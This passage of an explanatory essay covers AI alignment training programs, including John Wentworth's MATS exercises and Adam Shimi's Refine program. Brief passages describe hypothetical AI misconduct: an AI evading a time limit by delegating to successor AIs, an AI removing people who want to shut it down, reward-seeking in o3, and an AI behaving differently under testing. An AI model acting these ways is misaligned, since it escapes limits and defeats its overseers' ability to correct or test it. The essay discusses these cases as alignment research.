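Little of this is about Wentworth's own results, so someone who disagreed with him about alignment could still use most of weeks 2 to 4. Rohan guessed that Wentworth stressed some skills more than other researchers would, but thought many of them were uncontroversial.

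### What one participant got from it

Rohan's favourite exercises included the mathematical explanation in week 3 and the attempt to define boundaries in week 4. The definition exercise started from an essay in which Andrew Critch, another MATS mentor, argued that theories of rational choice lack a concept of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Small groups had about ten minutes to suggest a definition. Everyone then tried to improve one of the suggestions and considered what would go wrong if an AI relied on it. Nobody believed they had found the right definition, but Rohan, who had never thought of trying this, was surprised at how manageable it was.

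In experiment week, participants had to train a network to recognise handwritten digits and work out how its error changed as they adjusted its parameters. Rohan got little of this done, and several others struggled too. In the first week, Rohan had found it hard to name a personal view on alignment to argue about, and had no idea how to begin the programs for the unlimited computer. The conjecture workshop was exciting, but Rohan couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture, and never finished the written explanation due in week 3.

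Most of the exercises Rohan failed at assumed knowledge that the course didn't teach, such as linear algebra or the main proposals for aligning AI. The boundaries exercise, which worked well, needed only one essay as preparation. A week of workshops can give people practice in using what they know, but it can't help much if they haven't learnt the material yet.

Wentworth agreed in the comments that many of the exercises had needed more time and attention than he had given them. He thought that people with different backgrounds would get different things from the course, and that they had to try all the exercises because they were bad at predicting which would help. He thought he had seriously mishandled only the workshop on conjectures, where many people defined a concept but never made a claim about it. He had since recorded lectures on linear algebra, which he planned partly around what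 had confused participants in experiment week. Another participant had struggled with much the same exercises as Rohan, though these are two volunteers' impressions.

In the feedback session, participants presented their plans and Wentworth responded. Rohan thought most of the benefit came from Wentworth's interesting incidental remarks, and that people could also find such remarks by reading his many posts. But Rohan admitted that the session would probably have been more valuable with a more concrete plan. A mentor can't say much about a vague plan, and by the sixth week Rohan was still unsure how to divide time between learning and research.

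### What the course left out

Wentworth thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. Most of the extra time would go to technical study and practice with very hard problems.

His *Study Guide* (2021) describes the study and covers far more subjects than the guide Soares wrote for MIRI, which led through logic and probability to a particular open problem. Wentworth's list includes physics, economics, biology, control theory and several kinds of programming. He argues for breadth on the grounds that if a field's own tools could solve a problem, somebody would probably have solved it, so the missing tool is likely to come from another field. The first course or two in a subject teach a student its questions and tools. Later courses add less, and the student can look up the details when a problem requires them.

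Wentworth advised students to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. He also told them that if they met a system they couldn't model even in principle, they should study whichever field had the tools to model it. He remembered differential equations as the turning point in his own education, the course that took him from being able to model a few isolated things to being able to model all but a few.

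Wentworth told students to skip the core pure mathematics courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology, because more applied courses would review the useful parts. Garrabrant, by contrast, advised taking the introductory class in every branch of pure mathematics. Both based their advice on their own education. Wentworth acknowledged this, observing that alignment researchers disagreed wildly about how to enter the field and usually recommended something like the route they had taken.

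The list also reflects his guesses about what a successful theory of agency will look like. He recommends advanced economics partly because he thinks such a theory will very likely involve something like a market. If he is wrong, a student who follows the guide will have spent months on the wrong mathematics, though that time may not be wasted, since the tools are useful elsewhere.

Readers mainly objected to the list's length. One said nobody could cover it in a reasonable time, and advised students to find an established mentor who could tell them what they needed. Wentworth had already written that no one had to study all of it. Another reader thought students should study at least one narrow subject in extreme depth, because some changes of perspective come only that way. A third returned after four years, having studied most of the list. This reader had found it very useful for modelling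 the world, but was still waiting to see whether it would help improve the world.

Wentworth thought short exercises on the main concepts could probably provide 80% of the benefit of all this study, if someone went through every subject and wrote them. He hadn't done so because it would be a huge amount of work.

The other missing part was what he called practice on Hard Problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several famous ones. One was factoring large whole numbers efficiently, which would break much of the encryption then in use. Another was the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. He had spent even longer trying to beat the financial markets.

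Trainees had to aim to solve the problem outright, although Wentworth expected them to fail. Standard methods can make someone who only wants to "make progress" feel productive, but anyone who seriously tries to succeed where everyone else has failed soon sees that those methods won't be enough. They have to look for a deeper insight and for early signs of whether an idea is working. They also have to get used to working on a problem that nobody thinks they are qualified to solve.

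Famous mathematical problems have an advantage over alignment as training material, because a proof or an algorithm can clearly show that an idea was wrong. But a trainee who fails after a month has learnt only that this attempt didn't work, which is little evidence of whether their judgment has improved. A program that spends several months on problems it expects nobody to solve will also have almost no results that its funders can easily understand.

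### Where a trainee went

The best-documented trainee is Thomas Larsen, whom MATS still features on its website in 2026. He joined Wentworth's stream in summer 2022 and Soares's the following winter, and wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety during this time. Larsen continued his research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI.

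Larsen estimates that he learned alignment more than three times as fast with MATS as he would have alone. Without it, he says, he would have studied infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning in a world too complicated to model fully, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about what mattered. After MATS, he understood the problem more deeply and had a better idea of what to work on.

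This is the kind of change Wentworth wanted, and a good answer to the worry that learners get lost in the mathematics. But Larsen's testimonial covers both streams, so it isn't clear how much Wentworth's contributed, and MATS naturally features alumni who liked the program. Larsen now works on policy and forecasting, which may well be a good use of what he learned but did not add a conceptual researcher to the field.

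### Wentworth's later view

By the end of 2024, Wentworth had mostly given up hope that the field would agree on good questions and make faster progress. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published that December, he compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thought they worked on easy problems instead of the ones that mattered for human survival.

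He explained this partly by selection: people who work on easier problems are more likely to stay in the field, even when nobody does anything foolish. In his example, Alice and Bob enter the field through a program such as MATS. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, which Wentworth considers easier and less important. He gets some small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying.

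He also thought that newcomers flinch from the central difficulty. They see it for a moment, can't think of any way to begin, and go back to something easier. If someone argues them out of their excuse, they find another. Wentworth concluded that the field had to find people who could see a way to begin. He thought this required roughly the ability and knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blamed the shortage of such people on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He pointed to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a better example, since most people there seemed to him to have some idea of how to start on the hard problems.

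The essay got a mixed reception. One reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible choice of problems that people could solve. The reviewer read most of the essay as a complaint that other researchers didn't share Wentworth's taste. Another found it insightful but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* said Wentworth had left out one cause, which was that many people concluded any research in the style of agent foundations was hopeless when MIRI in effect declared defeat.

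Wentworth's most important conclusion for teaching was that there is no substitute for years of technical study. He wrote that he had tried to some extent to train people who lacked that background. In 2021 he had criticised organisations for selecting people instead of training them, but he now recommended selection himself. This was only a partial reversal, since he had always wanted people to study a great deal. He no longer expected a program like his to make up for a lack of study.

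His own teaching is fairly weak evidence for this conclusion. He had trained one apprentice in an arrangement he later thought badly ordered, and had taught groups for three weeks and then for six. He had said in 2022 that the training would take about a year, but he never ran a course of that length. The results suggest that a short course can't replace technical knowledge, and Rohan's difficulties fit this well. The results don't show what a full year of study and practice would do for the same people.

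Wentworth seems to have stopped teaching at MATS in 2023. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023) lists him as a mentor, but the final list for the following winter, in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* (2023), does not. He may have taught privately since then. His latest yearly plan, *The Plan* (2025), is entirely about research. He is trying to explain why very different minds might arrive at the same concepts, just as any observer of a gas would describe it by its energy, its volume and the number of its particles.

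## How do Wentworth's framing and conjecture exercises work?

Most of Wentworth's exercises each train a single habit, such as picturing an example or looking for the flaw in one's own plan. They usually take two people about an hour, and beginners could run many of them from the written instructions. A few depended on Wentworth more than he wanted, or failed in ways that suggest how to change them.

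### The Framing Practicum

*Framing Practicum* is a series of LessWrong posts that grew out of Wentworth's daily discussions with his apprentice, Aysajan. Each post teaches one frame, a concept people can use to decide what to notice and ask about a situation. The eleven frames include stable equilibrium, incentives and comparative advantage. Wentworth says much of what he gets from mathematics comes from frames like these rather than from detailed calculation.

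A frame has a trigger and an action. The trigger is noticing that the concept applies, and the action is asking the questions it suggests. The standard picture of stable equilibrium is a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a round bowl after a push. The trigger is noticing something that returns to the same state after a disturbance, or stays suspiciously constant despite daily ups and downs. The action is asking which influences only push the marble and which tilt or reshape the bowl. Anyone interested in the long run can ignore the pushes, unless one is strong enough to knock the marble out of the bowl.

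The task is to spend 15 to 30 minutes finding three examples of stable equilibrium unlike any you have thought of before. They don't have to be useful, or even correct. For each one, you then ask what would change the equilibrium and what you can ignore. The three examples below are adapted from readers' answers.

The number of houses on fire in a city is normally close to zero. A storm may start a dozen fires, but crews put them out and the number falls again. Someone using the frame would therefore study what sets the usual number, such as wiring standards, rather than the storm. They would also ask how many fires the crews could handle at once, because beyond that point the fires would spread.

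The number of tabs open in someone's browser also tends to return to a usual level. A person with five tabs open has no reason not to open another, but at around fifty the titles become unreadable and they close a batch. If they close every tab on Sunday, the number will probably be back to normal within days. A browser that lists tabs down the side of the screen would change the usual number, because the titles would become unreadable at a different point.

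Students tend to sit in the same seats at every lecture. If a visitor takes a student's seat for a day, the student returns to it at the next lecture. But if the visitor stays for a month, the student may settle somewhere else for good. Here the frame suggests that the class has many stable seating plans, and that a long enough disturbance can move it from one to another. A single day of assigned seats will therefore probably do little to get students to mix.

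*MATS Models* gives two reasons why this should help. First, people often fail to use a mathematical tool because they don't notice that it applies. Someone who has met equilibria only in physics will look for them only in physics, and searching for unusual examples should help them recognize equilibria elsewhere.

The other reason is that borderline examples force people to work out which parts of a concept are essential. One reader suggested planetary orbits as an example of stable equilibrium, then withdrew them because a small push leaves a planet in a slightly different orbit permanently. Air in a closed box is another borderline case, since the molecules never stop moving even when the pressure is steady. The *Framing Practicum* post on dynamic equilibrium treats this kind of equilibrium as a separate frame.

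The exercise gets harder as people get better at it, because they have used up the obvious examples. One reader had to avoid physics and markets to feel that they were finding examples rather than remembering them.

At MATS, people did this in pairs, with ten minutes for each concept. One person looked for examples while the other played the "duck", named after the rubber duck that programmers explain their code to, and offered small prompts, such as asking for a more concrete example. Rohan writes in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* that this was a pretty good exercise, but that some concepts suited it much better than others.

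Other people have also written instalments in Wentworth's format. DirectedEvolution (2021), another LessWrong user, wrote the *Framing Practicum* post on semistable equilibrium, where a system recovers from a push in one direction but not in the other. The post also borrows much of Wentworth's wording.

Accepting wrong answers encourages people to suggest more, but somebody still has to notice the mistakes. One reader offered a heavy rock as a stable equilibrium because its weight hardly changes. Another replied that mud will fall off a rock but a broken piece won't grow back, so the weight doesn't always return to what it was. Someone doing the exercise alone could easily have missed the mistake. In research, recognizing when a frame doesn't fit matters as much as recognizing when it does, but the instructions give much less practice in recognizing a poor fit.

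### From a party to a conjecture

The conjecture workshop starts with an intuition and aims to end with a mathematical claim that somebody could prove or refute. One person has the intuition, and the other facilitates. Wentworth's example is a host planning a party, which illustrates an idea about how any agent makes something unlikely happen.

| Step | The party | What the facilitator asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
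| Tell a concrete story | Ten people could all be doing different things one night, and the host wants them in one room | What does that correspond to physically? |
| Make a concrete claim | All ten invitations must give the same time and place; if half of them differ, there is no party | Can you give a physical example of that? |
| State the general claim | To steer the world into a small set of states, a system's actions must "point in the same direction" | Can you repeat that slowly? What should we call each thing in it, and what kind of thing is it? |
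| Make it formal | Many of the host's actions must score highly on a measure of how well they lead to a successful party | Can anything vary in the story but not in the mathematics, or the reverse? |
| Wiggle the example | The pair imagine the party changing in every way the mathematics allows | What can change in this example, what can't, and does the conjecture agree? |

For example, suppose each guest has 1,000 possible activities that night, all equally likely without an invitation. The ten guests then have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint outcomes. At one bit per halving, selecting a single outcome takes log₂(10³⁰), or about 100 bits, which is about ten bits per guest. If the guests decide independently, a host who forgets one invitation will get all ten people only one time in 1,000.

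A pair might first try to define steering as selecting an outcome with a given number of bits. Varying the example slightly shows the problem. Suppose the host sends five guests to the house and five to a restaurant across town, and everyone complies. The host has used 100 bits to determine how all ten people spend the evening, but there is no party. The definition is met even when the guests are sent to different addresses, while a party requires them all to go to the same one, so the definition doesn't capture what "the same direction" meant.

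Wentworth's formal version includes the target. It scores an action by E[log P′(X)], where X describes what everyone does that night and P′(X) is the probability of X given that the party succeeds. E is the average over everything that might happen after the action. Wentworth claims that many of the host's actions must score near the top of the range. Sending five people to the restaurant scores very low, because that evening would be almost impossible if the party had succeeded.

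The pair can keep wiggling, for example by supposing that one guest is ill. If P′ gives a party of nine a probability of zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, so any action that leaves the slightest chance of an absence gets the worst possible score, the same as sending no invitations. The pair must therefore decide whether nine guests would be enough. They might also ask whether the location matters. If it doesn't, the first guest can go anywhere and only the other nine have to match, which takes about 90 bits instead of 100. If any of this turns out to be vague, they go back to the story and start again.

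Even a good formula for steering is only a definition, and a conjecture needs some properties to assume and others that should follow from them. Here the pair could assume that each invitation influences one guest, that it supplies at most ten bits, and that the host reliably gets all ten guests to the chosen room. Every invitation must then point to that room, because ten invitations of at most ten bits each supply only just enough to steer all ten guests. This is easy to prove, but it depends heavily on the first assumption. Without it, the host could bring all ten guests with one message to a group chat, and there would be no other actions for that message to agree with.

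Many people in the winter 2022 group never reached this step. Wentworth had run the workshop before with people selected differently, and hadn't realised that this group needed him to stress the two sets of properties.

The timetable may have contributed, since the group had spent two of the previous three days writing and examining definitions. The written instructions have the same gap, because none of the facilitator's questions is about what the conjecture assumes and what is supposed to follow from it. Anyone running the workshop should add that question.

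### How to be annoying

The facilitator's job is to keep a mental picture of what the other person is describing and to ask a question whenever the picture becomes unclear. Wentworth claims that almost nobody asks for examples often enough, so he tells facilitators to interrupt and to ask for too many.

Facilitators must still keep their own ideas out, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the host says that the invitations must "point in the same direction". A good facilitator asks what is physically doing the pointing, rather than whether the host means that the invitations should be correlated. The host may well accept "correlated" because it sounds more precise, but ten invitations to the wrong address are also perfectly correlated, so the new word loses the host's original idea.

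It isn't always clear what counts as steering, since even asking whether the addresses could differ shows the host where to look for a problem. Under Wentworth's rule, the facilitator may ask such questions but must leave the answers to the other person. This is probably harder for an expert, who will often see the answer first. A beginner is less likely to take over, but may not notice that the story and the mathematics no longer match.

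### Examples and giant text files

The prototypical-example drill trains the same habit with less mathematics. You open a technical paper from an unfamiliar field, read the abstract one sentence at a time, and after each sentence describe a concrete example of what it might mean. Guessing is fine, and you aren't meant to look everything up. Your partner complains if an example is too vague. In a second version, one person explains an abstract argument while the other keeps demanding examples.

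Wentworth took the idea partly from the physicist Richard Feynman. When mathematicians explained a theorem to him, Feynman pictured an object and added features to it with each new condition. If the conclusion didn't hold for the object, he told them the theorem was false. An example can reveal an error in this way, although an example that fits the theorem doesn't prove it.

The MATS group practised on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. According to this theorem, any continuous function from a disk to itself leaves at least one point where it was. An obvious example is rotating the disk, which leaves the centre in place. Someone who pictured only rotation might conclude that the theorem is about centres, but shrinking the disk towards a point near its edge leaves that point in place instead.

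Wentworth adapted the giant text file from an exercise of Soares's. People open a blank document and write down everything they can think of about a topic, including hunches, possible experiments, and where each idea came from. Wentworth's topic was the general properties of systems that selection processes produce. People should write quickly and not try to connect everything to solving alignment.

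The file's main purpose was to supply ideas for the other exercises. But in the winter course, the file exercise came at the end of the fifth week, when most of the others were over. Rohan thought it was great and planned to repeat it, but wanted more time than the hour or so available. Anyone running the course again should probably put it first.

### The ball and the cup

In this exercise, a metal ball rolls down a toy-car track on a table and off the end. Participants have to place a cup on the floor so that the ball lands in it, and they get one try. They may measure anything and test parts of the run, for example by rolling the ball down the track and stopping it at the bottom.

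In *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) tell the story of two participants, based on several real workshops with some details changed to avoid giving the answer away. Alison treats the exercise as a textbook problem. She calculates the ball's speed from the height of the ramp, allowing for the energy that goes into making the ball spin, and misses the cup completely. She had noticed that the track bends, but ignored the bending because it seemed too hard to calculate.

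Robert first checks on video that the ball falls through the air as the textbook says. He then films it rolling down the track and sees how much the track bends. He realises that he only needs the ball's speed at the end of the track, which he can measure from the video, so he doesn't have to understand the bending. He repeats the measurement to see whether it is consistent, and the ball goes in.

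Small errors in speed matter a lot here. A ball takes about 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 75 cm high, so at 2 metres per second it lands 78 cm away. A 10% error in speed moves the landing point by about 8 cm, roughly the width of a cup.

Wentworth put the success rate at about 5–15% and attributed half of that to luck. One person succeeded because they accidentally dropped a factor of two in the calculation. About half of those who measured the speed from video succeeded, but he remembered only four such cases. One group had the right measurement but averaged it with a wrong calculation as a compromise between two members.

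An advantage of the exercise is that participants can check their answers against a physical result. But several readers thought the rules discouraged filming the ball all the way down the track, and Wentworth clarified the rules. Some failures may therefore have come from caution about the rules rather than bad research habits.

Wentworth and Lorell meant the single try as a metaphor for building advanced AI. One reader objected that filming the ball down the whole track was like letting an AI become dangerously powerful and switching it off just before it killed everyone. The ball also leaves the track at the same speed whether or not a cup is waiting, whereas an AI might behave differently in a test, so its builders would learn less from measuring the parts separately.

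Robert's video is also the kind of measurement Wentworth wanted small groups to invent in the fast experiment design exercise, because it gave the speed and also revealed the bending.

Wentworth's example from machine learning is to look at the largest singular values of a matrix, which show how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. If one is far larger than the rest, most of the information may be passing through a single dimension. Researchers can also use the same values to answer other questions. Groups might need less feedback from Wentworth if each were asked to name two surprising things its measurement could reveal.

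A less demanding exercise uses evidence that already exists. Participants pick an alignment proposal and look for its closest real-world counterpart. Wentworth chose the jury trial as the counterpart to having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, and he thought the mistakes juries make were a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first, and found that some proposals had no good counterpart.

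### A computer without limits

The hypercomputer exercise sets aside limits on computing speed to see what other difficulties remain. Participants imagine a USB stick that runs any program within microseconds, however many steps the program takes. They then try to write a program for one of six tasks, such as using a detailed physical description of a bacterium to work out what goals it has, if any.

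With this device, the program can simulate the bacterium in a vast number of environments. But it still has to return something, and it isn't obvious what kind of object a bacterium's goal would be. Participants can leave a function unwritten, with a note saying what it should do, as long as they think about its inputs and outputs. In this way, they turn a feeling of confusion into a specific missing definition.

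The exercise works only for people who can start it. Rohan couldn't, and so never reached the obstacles it was supposed to reveal. Wentworth had recommended choosing a task that seemed moderately confusing, but a beginner may find all six tasks equally baffling. A facilitator could help by first asking what a correct output would look like for one particular bacterium.

### The alignment game tree

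The game tree is the exercise most directly about alignment. One person lists proposals for aligning AI, others say how each would fail, and the first person tries to fix it. They continue until the tree becomes unmanageable, then look for recurring problems.

*Alignment Game Tree*, an unsigned document, gives the example of a proposal to build an AI that does one limited task with five minutes and limited resources. The objection is that the AI could hand the work to a chain of other AIs, or to one with no time limit. One repair is to ban successors, but that requires a rigorous definition of a successor. Another is to build an AI that really cares about finishing within five minutes, but defining this may be as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

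*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* describes a similar alternation between building and breaking proposals. Its author knows of no other way to train intuitions about which solutions are promising. Trainee scientists usually develop such intuitions by trying things that don't work. In this exercise, the partner's objections replace the failed experiments, so the quality of the training depends heavily on whether those objections are right.

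After the summer group complained that its shared document was unmanageable, Wentworth suggested using sticky notes or having some people only look for flaws. The winter group worked in twos and threes, which seems a sensible change, though someone then has to compare the trees.

People may also abandon a proposal too early just because it might fail. A reader of *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth's case for this kind of training, raised this worry. Wentworth replied that an objection matters when it represents a broad class of failures. Nobody can foresee every surprise, so a plan that fails at the first one won't work in practice. The breaker should therefore say what else would cause the same failure.

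### Do people converge on the truth or on the teacher?

Wentworth thinks that people who explore the game tree for long enough will keep running into the same few obstacles, and so find the important subproblems. As evidence, he says that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, reached ontology identification by very different paths. This is the problem of finding a human concept such as diamond in an AI's model of the world. Christiano spent years on what Wentworth considers dead ends, then reached the problem within months of adopting a builder-and-breaker method.

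Three people reaching the same problem would be stronger evidence that the problem matters if they had reached it independently. Garrabrant worked at MIRI, where ontology identification had been on the agenda since 2014, and all three belonged to the same small field. Wentworth also chose the examples himself and judged that the three were working on essentially the same problem. He didn't count people who had used similar methods and reached different problems.

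His trainees were even less independent. Before the second game tree in the winter course, they looked at Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, a catalogue of reasons why alignment is hard, and at Wentworth's criticisms of popular proposals. Four of the six hypercomputer tasks had already required them to find goals or concepts inside a system, or to get two systems to agree on an object, and these problems are closely related to his favourite one. If the trainees then saw his favourite problem everywhere, they might have discovered something important or learned what Wentworth was looking for. The first game tree came before any of this, so comparing it with the second would be more informative.

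The unsigned document partly supports the claim. At least three of its proposals run into the question of how to tell what a neural network values. But its writers had been reading the same literature, since one of their objections is the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for an AI's abilities suddenly outrunning its alignment. Other branches end in different problems, such as values that drift a little each time one AI trains the next.

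Wentworth's measure of success has a similar problem. He guessed that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, and that the summer program had saved the median participant about three of those years. He based this on how mature participants' project ideas seemed to him, and called the estimate very tentative and subjective. If he considers ideas mature when they address the obstacles he believes in, participants will score better as they come to agree with him, whether or not he is right.

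People disagree about which ideas are bad. Wentworth's main example of a bad idea was training one AI to help align another. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest this first. Hubinger replied that the idea wasn't crazy or bad, and that the problem was that each version of it was an entire research topic.

Radford Neal, another commenter, pointed out that progress might require noticing that a standard objection is wrong. Neal thought this was easier when the objection came from a paper than from a mentor in conversation. Wentworth answered that he gave trainees very little feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to defer to him. He said they should do these exercises with peers.

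Wentworth made an exception for a few days of an exercise called "train a shoulder John", in which participants learned to predict his objections. They also spent a day learning to predict Yudkowsky's. Wentworth called the result a model of John so that people would keep it separate from their own views. He thought this had worked, because one participant would sometimes hear his objection, say that their John model had predicted it, and still disagree.

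Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, worried more about people adopting someone else's concepts than about them adopting the conclusions. He thought alignment research had probably suffered because too many people had trained a "shoulder Eliezer", which pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth admitted that people disagreeing with him wasn't quite direct evidence that they had kept their own concepts. Adopted concepts are harder to detect than adopted conclusions, because a trainee could reject every one of Wentworth's conclusions and still never ask a question that his concepts leave out.

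It is also doubtful that there is one set of central subproblems to find. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that researchers use the word "alignment" for different aims, partly because they fear different dangers, and that work towards one aim can set back another. A group that fears an AI with hidden goals will get stuck on how to read those goals, while one that fears a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI will get stuck on a different problem. Better control over the AI's goals could make the second group's problem worse.

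The game tree can still teach people to attack their own plans. The objection that a time-limited AI could delegate its work is good regardless of who taught it. But the claim that the exercise leads people to the right subproblems needs a fairer test, with groups that haven't read Yudkowsky or Wentworth and that start from different dangers.

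## Why did Refine's organiser judge it a failure?

Adam Shimi judged Refine a failure because he had designed it to produce radically new research agendas, and none of its five participants finished with one. Like Kulveit, he worried that trainees pick up their teacher's concepts along with the skill, and he wanted to train conceptual researchers without giving them a ready-made view of the problem. Refine ran at Conjecture from August to October 2022. In November, Shimi wrote that he had no plans for a second cohort.

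### The case against apprenticeship

Shimi explained his reasons shortly before the program began, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He didn't think any existing approach would solve alignment, though he expected many to be "productive mistakes", ideas that are wrong or incomplete but worth building on. From the history of science, he believed that difficult discoveries usually come from many people attacking a problem from different angles, each finding part of the evidence, and rarely from a lone genius. He concluded that alignment needed more angles, and that conceptual researchers were the main source of them.

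Shimi thought the programs available mostly trained people for existing agendas. He called MATS an "accelerated PhD" because trainees worked under an established researcher and learned the field through that researcher's concepts. For example, a trainee of Wentworth's might attribute a new failure to the AI's concepts, while a trainee of Critch's might attribute it to interactions among many AIs and companies. Shimi called these inherited assumptions "ontological commitments" and thought they made it hard for people to explore a very different approach later. He saw the same drawback in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that he thought strongly reflected researcher Richard Ngo's views.

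Many people who tried to start alone believed they had to read all the previous literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi thought none of this was true. The field has more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas matter more than complete knowledge. A lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy, and newcomers can learn the machine learning they need or choose a problem that doesn't depend on it.

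They also got almost no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum, so people mostly had to ask other researchers directly, and beginners usually didn't know any. Without feedback, they found it hard to stay motivated or to tell whether their work was relevant to the central problem.

An ordinary mentor can provide the feedback, but then the trainee inherits the mentor's assumptions. Shimi proposed a "generalist mentor", who would understand alignment well enough to see the merits and flaws of almost any approach and would not recruit people to a particular one. Using generalist mentors would also save time for the few established conceptual researchers. Shimi was the only generalist mentor for the first cohort. He had assumptions of his own, since Hubinger had mentored him two years earlier and he now led a team at Conjecture that studied why alignment is hard.

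### Three months, five people

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, paid for the program. It covered participants' travel and housing and gave them a stipend, which Shimi had first advertised as about $3,000 a month after tax. Participants didn't have to work on Conjecture's research or on Shimi's. The plan was to start in France, for administrative reasons, and then move to Conjecture's offices in London.

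Shimi's first requirement was that applicants be "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good startup founders. Graham meant people who don't give up and keep trying new methods, because they can't know in advance how hard a problem will be. Shimi's second priority was access to unusual ideas and frames, and his third was an understanding of alignment. He thought knowing the field helped people get started but could also keep them from considering ideas that seemed odd by its standards.

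Conjecture named the five participants as Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had close contact with the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before the program started, the participants read posts by Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and Soares, who see the alignment problem quite differently. The schedule then called for two weeks of reading, presentations and debate, first on the history and philosophy of science and then on how researchers can know anything about alignment. For the other ten weeks, each participant developed an idea and discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If the discussion suggested a new direction, the participant followed it;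 otherwise, they wrote up the idea and started on another.

Refine also set aside days for writing blog posts. The second came after the first week of work on participants' own ideas and produced fewer posts than the first. In *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, Shimi wrote that it had still gone well, because people who published nothing had found interesting research or reading while trying to write.

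Some of the results appear on the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page. Bricman wrote about comparing alignment proposals across different risk scenarios and about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones. Chin asked what would happen if people treated AI safety like an ordinary engineering safety problem, and also wrote *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*. Gietelink Oldenziel's contributions included *All the posts I will never write*.

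### Epistemological vigilance

Most of the discussion was about two ideas that Shimi had been developing. The first, epistemological vigilance, means making the assumptions behind a theory or method explicit and questioning them. Suppose a researcher asks children to sort their games into three categories, then treats the result as evidence that children think in those categories. The children had no way to show otherwise, because the researcher chose the categories. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, took the idea from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and two colleagues, who had borrowed the term from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard.

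Shimi listed six assumptions that often work elsewhere in science and engineering but that alignment researchers should question.

| Assumption | Where it works | Why it may fail for advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundedness: the problem has known limits | Engineers can estimate the greatest load on a bridge | Nobody knows a limit on what AI could do, apart from the laws of physics |
| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Physicists can study a real fluid | AI of the relevant power did not yet exist |
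| Iteration: people can safely try again | Apollo engineers tested their equipment until it stopped breaking | The first serious failure could be irreversible |
| Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what could happen now predicts the future | Gas molecules in a box | A powerful AI could bring about situations that are now extremely unlikely |
| Closedness: researchers can study the system in isolation | Many physics experiments | An AI could use something the model leaves out, just as an attacker can learn secrets from a chip's power consumption |
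| Newtonian reactions: interventions have simple, predictable effects | Pushing a ball | An AI could reach the same result another way, just as cancer cells can adapt when a drug blocks one signalling pathway |

The assumptions also affect one another, so a plan that takes account of one problem can depend on ignoring another. For example, someone who notices that advanced AI isn't available to study may suggest waiting until it is, but this works only if people can safely learn from their mistakes with the first such systems.

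Shimi asked people to consider the six assumptions, and was happy for them to argue that an assumption held. For boundedness, they could look for a solution that works without limits, show that a useful limit exists, or find a way to enforce one. He objected only when people assumed a limit in order to make a proof possible. Conjecture, however, expected all six to fail by default.

Direct access has probably changed the most since 2022. Researchers can now measure reward-seeking in a real model, as in the experiment on o3. Such results may not hold for much more capable systems, for reasons given in other rows of the table.

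### Unbounded atomic optimisation

The second idea, "unbounded atomic optimisation", was Shimi's attempt to describe what different stories of AI catastrophe have in common. By optimisation he meant pushing the world towards a particular set of states. Optimisation is unbounded if nobody knows how strong the push could become, and atomic if nobody can in practice interrupt it. He took "atomic" from distributed computing, where other processes can't observe an atomic operation half finished. One reader found the word unhelpful and preferred "uninterruptible".

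Shimi thought two stories about AI shared the same abstract danger. In the first, which is well known, an AI improves itself so quickly that nobody has time to react. In the second, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to many AIs, and nobody can stop the process because everyone would have to stop together. He was frustrated by people who dismissed AI risk because they couldn't believe the first story, since they often accepted the danger when he told them the second.

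The concept also shows how a modest goal could go wrong. Suppose an AI has to ensure that the United States produces 20 billion paperclips a year, which Shimi put at about twice current production. The AI could reach this target once without taking over the world. But if it must be as certain as possible of reaching it every year, there is no limit to the effort it could put in, because it can use any extra power to remove whatever might interfere, such as a steel shortage or people who want to switch it off.

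Shimi wanted participants to use this concept as a common starting point and find new frames by adding details. Prosaic researchers, for example, add the assumption that the optimisation will come from neural networks. He admitted that his own views had influenced the concept and that it includes the assumption that the problem is hard. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes would have to reject it from the start.

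So Refine may not have avoided ontological commitments. Shimi's concept was more general than most mentors' agendas, but it still directed participants toward a particular kind of problem. This may partly explain why their ideas resembled existing ones, although Shimi didn't give this explanation.

### None out of five
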